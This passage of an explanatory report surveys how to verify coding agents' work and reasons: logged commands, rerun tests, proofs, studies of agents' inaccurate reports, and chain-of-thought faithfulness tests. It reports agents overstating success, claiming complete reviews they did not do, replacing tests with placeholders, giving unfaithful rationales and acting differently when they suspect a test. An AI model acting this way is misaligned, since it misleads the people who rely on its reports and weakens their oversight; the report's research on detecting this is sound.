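| `collect-info` | Looking without changing anything | Finding the slow query |
| `setup` | Preparing tools or test data | Installing a load-testing program |
| `test-hypothesis` | Trying to confirm or refute a belief | Timing the page with an index |
| `change-state` | Making a lasting change that is part of the result | Generating the cache's settings file |
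| `verify` | Confirming finished work | Running the tests at the end |
| `revert` | Undoing an earlier change | Removing the index |
| `cleanup` | Deleting its own temporary files | Deleting the test data |

The type depends on the agent's purpose, so the same command can have different types. Running the tests is `test-hypothesis` when the agent expects a particular failure and `verify` when it is confirming finished work. The reason for a `test-hypothesis` must state the belief and what would refute it. For the shop, this might be "An index should bring the 95th percentile below 100 ms; a higher result would refute this."

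The software logs each command with its reason and result before the next command starts. It also lists every `revert` in a section on dead ends. The index would appear in that section, with the 140 ms result earlier in the log, even if the agent's final description omitted it.

Because the types are fixed, a simple program can look for commands that contradict their labels. It can refuse a `collect-info` command that deletes a file, for example, without understanding the task. A team could also require a person's approval for every `change-state` and `revert` command.

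Monperrus gives one example of a stated reason that exposed a mistake. A model fixing a script that counted customers gave a reason that included the belief that there should be four, but the instructions implied seven. Someone reading the reasons could have caught this before the final check failed, while the commands alone didn't show it. This is the only such example, and Monperrus presents only a few runs. The stronger model mostly avoided `test-hypothesis`, which Monperrus considers more honest than inventing a hypothesis, but as a result the log contains few beliefs in the form that is easiest to refute.

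Monperrus concedes that the method "buys legibility, not truth", and it uses extra tokens on every command. He also argues that the record cannot be selective because every step adds a line to it. This seems true of the commands but not of the reasons given for them. An agent that copied the value 60 from a neighbouring file could still log "60 seconds is within the specification" as its reason.

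### Why the checker should rerun the tests

A log of commands and results lets a reviewer repeat the agent's work. This is safer than relying on the agent's summary, because such reports often contain false claims. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between AI agents, gives a worked example in which an agent repairs a payments service and reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." The project's list of dependencies shows that the agent also added a package without approval. RAILS ranks evidence by its source, with the agent's own report lowest.

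Rereading code is also a poor substitute for running it. Course slides from UT Austin describe how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's benchmark score from 52.8 to 66.5. The original agent would write a solution, reread it, decide it looked fine and stop. LangChain made several changes, and according to the slides, the largest part of the gain came from requiring the agent to run a check before finishing.

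The checker also has to run the right test. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe the workflow at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design tool. A server there once accepted a request to install a new version before the running software had changed. An agent could have cited the server's reply as proof of success, but the reply showed only that the server had received the request. The company now requires evidence from the running software.

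Evidence also applies only to the version of the code it was collected on. At MewDesign, someone added a commit after a change was approved, and the workflow blocked reuse of the earlier test results. Of five changes that reached this stage, three went to a test release and two stopped. Pang and colleagues had no comparison group and present this as early evidence that the method is workable.

If every edit cancelled every result, though, a busy team would spend most of its time repeating tests. Tiwari and colleagues tie each claim to a hash, a short string computed from a module's contents and everything the module depends on. When any of that code changes, the hash changes and the claim becomes stale. They tested this on five public projects by treating four randomly chosen modules as edited. Depending on the project, 7.9% to 81.9% of claims needed a new check. A hash of only the module's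 own contents missed 23% to 68% of the stale claims.

For the shop, a change to the database library would invalidate the 60 ms result, but a change to the help pages would not. However, the hash covers only code, so if the shop's managers cut the limit on how old prices can be to ten seconds in a document stored elsewhere, the claim about the specification would still appear up to date.

Even a real rerun can give a false result if the agent has changed the tests. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' trials, a scripted agent broke the code and put a placeholder in place of the test that would have caught the fault. The remaining tests passed, but the tool blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. The tool blocked all nine dishonest scripts and let through the three honest ones, but the same people wrote the scripts and the checks. An agent that replaced every test with an empty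 one would keep the count the same. Tiwari and colleagues say the tool checks whether evidence is plausible, not whether it is sufficient.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. The author writes a precise statement about the program and the logical steps that prove it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step, so a proof requires less trust in its author than most other kinds of evidence. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

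In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. They turned each test's expected outcome into a statement about the compiled program, and Claude wrote proofs for a checker called Rocq. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

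OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines and says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion lines. Either way, the proofs are too long for anyone to review by hand, but the checker makes such a review unnecessary.

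People still have to review what the proofs are about. These proofs describe a model of a single-threaded program running on one type of processor, with a model of how Linux behaves. Keles notes that both models also need checking, and recommends saying which properties of a program have been proved instead of calling it "verified". The property proved here is also limited. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's software would not crash if it gave one customer another customer's discount.

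A valid proof can also be worthless because the statement it proves contains a mistake. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells verification, gives an example from a test of AI translation into formal language. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step, that if 3^*x* = 5 then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

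*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of tools for agents that write proofs, including an audit of each proof. The audit checks whether the proof justifies the claim, whether the claim applies to the intended inputs and behaviour, and whether other people can inspect the assumptions and reproduce the checker's output.

Even a proof of the right property does not show that the design was the right choice. Suppose the agent proves that the shop's service never shows a cached price more than 60 seconds after reading it from the database. This is stronger evidence that the cache obeys its time limit than any number of tests. But a five-second cache, a service with no cache, and the rejected index would all satisfy the same property, and the index would show customers more current prices. The case for the cache depends on the measured difference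 between 60 and 140 ms, and on the shop's willingness to show prices up to a minute old in return.

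## How accurately coding agents report what they did

Rerunning tests and reading logs takes time, and a reviewer could reasonably skip both if agents' reports were nearly always right. Published estimates of how often the reports are wrong range from under 2% to more than a third, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

### 435 reports checked against their logs

Yang and colleagues found the higher estimate, 37.24%. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of real coding sessions, and took one work report from each session that had one. They excluded 32 reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435.

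One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and command records that came before it, and a second verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. An unsupported claim may therefore still be true. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely for lack of a test, and they left it unresolved if the relevant records were missing.

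By this standard, 162 reports contained at least one inaccurate claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A reviewer who finds one inaccurate claim in a report has good reason to check the rest, because 100 of the 162 had more than one.

Unresolved claims did not count as errors, so the true share in this sample could be higher than 37%. The sample comes from early adopters who agreed to publish logs of their work on public projects. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of these reports, not an estimate for all coding agents.

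### What the inaccurate claims were about

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases to study what kinds of error agents make. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had identified 1,221 episodes in which an agent misreported its work. Yang and colleagues kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, and were able to classify 339 claims.

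| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the work to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Blaming one component for a fault without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Citing a health check on the old version as proof that the new one works |

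The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

The database repair described earlier, in which the agent's routine discarded every command, is a case of overstated success. In another case, a user asked an agent to update a pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

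The health check in the table comes from an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new build had not started. A reviewer who asked this agent for evidence would have received a genuine passing result, but for the old version.

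In all three cases the agent did real work but claimed to have achieved more than it had. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of 547 confirmed failures reported on GitHub, likewise found that agents tend to prioritize appearing to succeed over executing correctly.

Faulty explanations are less common, but of the four categories they are the closest to a design rationale. In one project, an audio player produced no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent's report then stated as fact that this component's output "doesn't carry audio data". Nobody had tested the component separately, and later work that bypassed the whole chain of components did not show which one was at fault. If a team copied that sentence into a decision record, later developers might avoid a component that works.

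These shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. People soon notice a missing database table, but they may never discover that an explanation was wrong, so the true share of faulty explanations could be higher than 12.4%. Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, and one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

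### A detector that reads the log

Yang and colleagues used the four categories to build FaithDetector, an automatic checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The checker reads the complete report and the trajectory before it. The researchers withheld everything after the report, including users' complaints.

FaithDetector first picks out the checkable claims, then searches the trajectory for the records that should support each one. The categories determine what it checks: whether the log shows the reported observation, whether the evidence is about the thing the agent named, whether the work covers everything the agent claimed, and whether the records support the explanation. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, quotes the evidence and gives its reasons.

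One agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The saved code loaded more items only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy, but the baseline missed it. In the baseline, the same model was given the same records and was simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

The researchers compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

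| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Inaccurate claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Accurate claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Precision (flags that were right) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall (inaccurate claims caught) | 87.0% | 59.7% |

If a team received 320 reports a day with errors at this rate, the reports would contain about 380 inaccurate claims, or roughly one claim in five. FaithDetector would flag about 330 of these and miss about 50. It would also flag about 33 accurate claims. About one in thirty of the claims it left unflagged would be inaccurate.

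This large improvement would help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it is less reassuring when a single claim matters a great deal, such as a statement that a security fix is live. Recall also weights all errors equally, so the missed 13% could be miscounted files or failed deployments. Yang and colleagues recommend that a person verify the evidence for any claim on which a deployment or security decision depends.

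Some of FaithDetector's false alarms come from its stricter standard of proof. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had generated a file. According to the log, the file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates the file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

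The scores may be somewhat too high, since the same team wrote the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector. Yang and colleagues also warn against training agents with an imperfect detector, because the agents might learn to make claims it misses. Such a detector can check what an agent did, but not whether a stated reason influenced its choice.

Other attempts to use AI as a judge have gone much worse. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five models read transcripts of customer-service agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real successes. The judges tended to believe agents that ended with a confident statement such as "your refund has been processed". These judges were older than GPT-6 Astra,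 so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a team would probably do better asking a model to check each claim against the log than asking for one verdict on the whole task.

### Pull request descriptions compared with diffs

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 406 of them, or 1.7%.

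With so many pull requests, they relied on a formula. It combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × *scope* + 0.4 × *file types* + 0.3 × *task type*

*Scope* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. *File types* measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, appear in the diff. *Task type* measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

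Suppose the shop's agent writes that it added a cache and a test for stale prices, but the diff contains no test file. If the description scores 0 for file types and 1 for the other two measures, its total is 0.60, just low enough to count. If the agent did add the test file but falsely reports that the page's loading time fell from 800 to 120 milliseconds, the description could score a perfect 1, because the formula cannot check measurements.

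Two researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to set the threshold and test the formula. The formula flagged 55% of the mismatches they identified, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that were not in the code, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or used generic text.

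Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they had such a mismatch and 16.0 hours if they didn't. One agent, GitHub Copilot, accounts for much of the gap in acceptance, so the gap may not mean that reviewers noticed the false descriptions and rejected them. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of these. Without Copilot, the published figures give an acceptance rate of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and about 82% for the rest.

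Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents wrote a description but never delivered the code. A reviewer would reject an empty pull request whatever its description said. The link between mismatch and rejection remained after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and change size, but they do not claim causation.

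Two other studies from January 2026 found that agents' descriptions mostly match their code. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used language models to turn each description and diff into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two lists were. Similarity averaged 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on one measure, and 0.83 and 0.78 on another.

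*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents did slightly better than people at describing individual commits (median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68) and slightly worse at summarising whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). The pull request measure compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so a false statement that appears in both could raise the score.

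Similarity is a weak test of accuracy. "The cache keeps prices for 60 seconds" and "the cache keeps prices for 600 seconds" have almost identical wording, but at most one of them is true. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness. Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests, so they left out most of the kind of pull request that Gong and colleagues flagged. All three studies used the same public dataset, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

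### Why 1.7% and 37% do not conflict

| | Yang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A work report with any inaccurate claim | A pull request description, scored as a whole |
| Threshold | One false or unsupported claim | A score below 0.61, with partial mismatches counted as aligned |
| Evidence | The log of messages, commands and outputs | The diff and the type of task |
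| Method | People labelled the claims | A formula that finds 55% of serious mismatches |
| Result | 37.24% of 435 | 1.7% of 23,247 |

Measured inaccuracy rates depend heavily on the unit being judged and the threshold for calling it inaccurate. A sampled report contains about six checkable claims on average, and one bad claim is enough to count the whole report as inaccurate. A pull request description can contain the same bad claim and still broadly match its diff.

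The evidence matters at least as much as the size and type of a change. If the shop's agent writes "all tests pass" without running them, you can tell from the log that the claim is false, but not from the diff. The same is true of a health check on the wrong version or a fix pushed to the wrong repository. A formula based only on the size and type of a change would miss most of the overstated success that Yang and colleagues describe.

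The formula's low recall explains much less. If the formula is as accurate on the full set as it was on the 600 labelled pull requests, correcting for its missed mismatches and false alarms would raise the 1.7% to only about 2.4%.

The studies also sampled different agents and periods. OpenAI's Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied, and the dataset they used ends in the summer of 2025. SWE-chat's sessions are from 2026, and Tang and colleagues report that Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses they examined from it. Gong and colleagues also found large differences between agents, with serious mismatches in 8.7% of Copilot's pull requests but only 0.4% of Devin's.

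The 1.7% figure gives reviewers some assurance that a description is about roughly the right change, but the 37% figure is more relevant when they are deciding whether to believe that the agent ran the tests or that the fix works.

### Whether reports are becoming more accurate

Tang and colleagues have the best data on change over time, though it is indirect. They studied 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. In one, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, and in the next message the developer reported an error about a missing database column.

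The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers complained about, not of all the agents' reports. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the rate of problems per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 50 per thousand messages while the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 12.5 per thousand messages.

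Even the increase in false reports as a share of all problems is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both groups, but neither increase was statistically significant. Part of the overall rise may therefore come from the growing number of command-line sessions in the later months, because false reports make up a larger share of the problems in those sessions. Developers may also have become better at noticing false reports, or may have stopped checking the agents' reports, and researchers can't use the logs to distinguish these changes from a change in the agents.

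AI companies report progress on related measures. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. But tests of newer models suggest the problem is far from solved. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of documents or code and report the scope of their review. The researchers used the logs to see which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

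In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in either way ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, a model's capability made no clear difference to this share.

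Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. However, the researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates should not be applied to an ordinary small change such as the shop's cache.

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. If the scoring system can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, an agent that reports a gap may score worse than one that conceals it. They note that OpenAI had earlier tried to correct the problem in its o3 model by rewarding honest admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

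Agents' reports seem to be more trustworthy when they admit a gap than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested how well AI models build and improve other agents, compared the models' final reports with their logs, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time should start with the reports that claim everything works.

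## Whether the stated reason is the real one

Logs can expose a false claim about a test run, but they are much less useful for exposing a false reason. The second shop's agent said it rejected a separate cache server to avoid a new dependency. Suppose its brief, the shop's written request, includes the sentence "no new dependencies". The log would look the same whether the agent followed that sentence or ignored it and built the kind of cache it builds in every project. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the agent would have done without the sentence, and the log of a single run can't show that.

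Many logs also include the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This may contain a reason, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model has no access to the internal process behind its own output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model had partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

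Two of Barez and colleagues' criteria for a faithful chain of thought are especially useful for design rationales. A stated reason is causally relevant if changing it would change the conclusion. An explanation is complete if it includes every factor that was critical to the choice, though it need not describe the whole computation. The shop agent's reason could be causally relevant but incomplete if the agent also avoided the server because no neighbouring file used one.

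### Planting a hint

The most common test of completeness gives a model a reason that the researchers already know about.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Random variation aside, the hint must have caused the switch, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

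Barez and colleagues recount the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models used a hint in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

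In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. If coding agents behave similarly, a reviewer who reads only the pull request description will miss many influences recorded in the log. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

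A coding agent learns most of what it knows about a project through tools, by opening files and running commands. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information affects what models disclose about its influence. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a tool result, and checked whether the models explicitly stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. A value of 60 copied from a neighbouring file also reaches the agent through a tool, but nobody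 has shown that the result carries over from political opinions to code.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many explanations that omit a hint are incomplete rather than false, because a model may mention the hint if it writes several explanations. With the professor's hint, the acknowledgement rate for one small model rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts, though two others stayed below 50%. With two less obvious kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference. A reviewer normally gets only one rationale, and if it is incomplete, the reviewer still doesn't see the missing reason.

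Other experiments alter the reasoning instead of the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a chain of thought and made the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, mostly because it ignored the error, but in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) judged 49.7% of the outputs of 12 open models unfaithful, with the failures concentrated in mathematics and code. Accuracy did not reliably predict faithfulness. A small cache is probably an easy task for a current agent, so the agent's written reasoning may have had little effect on the code.

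### CHIVE: editing the prompt and asking again

Tests that use planted hints cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from behaviour that occurs without planted hints. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most taken from real conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 counterfactual tests, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the tests support the proposed explanation.

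In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanations usually gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE tried several edits.

| Edit to the prompt | How often Gemma got the range wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 responses |
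| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 1 of 30 |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | About 57% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | About 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | About 73% |

The names had misled Gemma into treating the parameters as the limits of the range. The other edits rule out the surrounding code as the cause and show that even an explanatory comment did not correct the mistake.

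CHIVE can also detect a false reason. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The stated reason was plausible because the show is popular, but its position on the list mattered more.

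A full investigation costs about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model. That excludes the cost of running the model under study, which is small when each response is at most 500 tokens but could be large for a coding agent that works for an hour.

Reading the reason directly from the model's internal activity would take less work. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools: activation oracles, which answer questions about that activity; natural-language autoencoders, which describe it in words; and sparse autoencoders, which break it into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted, with or without one of the tools, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, where guessing would score 0.5. The tools often picked up both the feature and the behaviour but almost never the link between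 them. When the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Training models to predict their own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of past investigations to train two Qwen models to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change what they had done. On new investigations, both improved substantially and came close to Opus 4.8. They also improved, but unevenly, on planted hints, which were not in the training data. When users had stated an opinion about a personal dispute, the smaller model at first always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of cases where it was true and 9% of cases where it was false. On exam questions with planted answers, the figures were 83% and 53%. The larger model rarely answered yes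 even after training.

The trained models did not seem to be observing their own workings, because a different model that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results, and the resulting confident, specific explanations often led stronger models to predict the behaviour wrongly.

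### When the framing changes the decision

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) applied counterfactual tests to decisions that came with written rationales. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to look at optional safety evidence before launching a system. Tafveez took cases in which a model had declined, changed one thing and asked again.

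One edit replaced an offer of general background records with a statement that a named report might exist, without changing the likelihood or severity of a problem. Depending on the model, this reversed 48% to 80% of the decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the new rationales mentioned the change. Conversely, when Tafveez raised the stated likelihood of a problem, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in at least 92% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

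The framing test used only 25 cases per model, and Tafveez chose them because they seemed close to the tipping point. The edit also had to reword some of the information about risk. The results therefore show that framing can decide the outcome, but they don't show how often it does. Still, a reviewer who relied on these rationales would have overestimated the influence of probability and underestimated the influence of framing.

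### A test for the rejected cache server

The same method works for a design reason. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), on matching patients to clinical trials, states that if a decision-maker names a condition as pivotal, changing that condition should change the decision. The shop's agent gave avoiding a new dependency as its reason, so the shop can delete "no new dependencies" from the brief and see what the agent builds.

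1. Restore the code, tools and model version from the original run, and remove any saved notes that mention the earlier decision.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a rejection. Here, it is a finished diff that adds a cache but does not use a separate cache server, whatever the description claims.
3. Run the agent 30 times with the original brief and 30 times without the sentence.
4. Run it another 30 times with an unrelated sentence deleted, such as one about the format of commit messages.

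The last group is a control, in case the agent reacts to any change in the brief. *SpecPath* (2026), which tests how coding agents respond when the same requirements are presented in different ways, recommends choosing controls to match the rival explanation. To find out whether the exact wording matters, for example, the shop could paraphrase the sentence instead of deleting it.

The numbers below are invented and show how many of the 30 runs in each group reject the server.

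| Original brief | "No new dependencies" deleted | Unrelated sentence deleted | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 27 | The sentence influenced the choice |
| 28 | 18 | 27 | The sentence matters in some runs |
| 28 | 27 | 28 | The agent rejects the server anyway |
| 28 | 9 | 11 | Many small edits change the choice |

The third result would not prove the stated reason false, because the agent might avoid new dependencies without being told to. The shop could then replace the sentence with "new dependencies are welcome". If the agent still rejected the server 27 times, avoiding a dependency would probably not be its main reason.

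An agent can make different choices from the same brief, so the shop can learn almost nothing from a single rerun. If the agent rejects the server half the time on average, a group of 30 runs will usually contain 10 to 20 rejections, and two groups can differ by several runs by chance. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved it by at most 15. The fall from 28 to 18 is about 33 points, which is between those thresholds, so the shop would need more runs to decide.

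**Redundant reasons.** Suppose the company handbook also discourages new services. The agent may then reject the server even without the sentence, although the sentence alone would have been enough. Barez and colleagues describe a similar "Hydra effect" inside models, in which another route to an answer takes over when researchers block the first. The shop can test for this by deleting the sentence in one group of runs, the handbook rule in another, and both in a third. With the original brief, that makes four groups and 120 runs. If only the double deletion changes the choice, either rule was sufficient. But a redundant reason that nobody has thought of won't be deleted.

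**Agents that recognise a test.** A copy of the shop's code with no customers or recent activity may look artificial, and an agent that notices this may behave differently. Gema and colleagues searched chains of thought for signs that the model suspected a test. For 11 of the 15 models, fewer than 5% showed such signs in every condition, but the rate reached 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 in one condition. Removing those transcripts barely changed the results. This check can't detect a model that suspects a test but doesn't write that down, so it's important that the copy looks like ordinary work.

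The agent also shouldn't be able to run the test before it gives its reasons. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied an agent that designed prediction systems and explained its choices. They checked each claim by changing the design to contradict it and measuring whether performance fell. This tests whether a reason holds for the finished design, not whether it influenced the agent. On a credit-scoring task, giving the agent access to the check raised the pass rate for tested claims from 40% to 50%, but a score for the agent's reasons on unseen data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from the scoring rules. Even so, the explanations would have seemed to improve if judged by the pass rate alone.

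The basic cache test needs 90 full coding sessions to examine one sentence of a rationale. At a dollar a session, that costs $90, plus the labor to set up the test and read the results. The test measures how the agent tends to choose in this situation, but it can't prove what caused the choice in the original run.

### Does the real reason matter if the justification is sound?

A shop owner might reasonably object to paying for 90 sessions to study the agent's motive. The specification permits the cache, the measurements show that it works, and a separate server would add a dependency. All of this would be true even if the agent would have built the same cache anyway. Parnas and Clements accepted tidied rationales on similar grounds, and teams do not make human colleagues repeat their work to test their motives. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise suggest treating an AI's explanations as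 arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how it reached its decision. An argument can reveal an assumption or an overlooked alternative regardless of where it came from.

But Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be both faithful and useful, and they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That claim seems too strong for a reviewer who has checked the evidence independently. It is more convincing when somebody uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do next.

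Suppose the shop installs a cache server for another purpose, so using it no longer adds a dependency. If the agent's stated reason was the real one, the agent should now be more willing to use the server for the product page. If it builds in-process caches out of habit, it will probably build another one and find a new justification. The original rationale was sound either way, but it helps predict the agent's next change only if it was the real reason.

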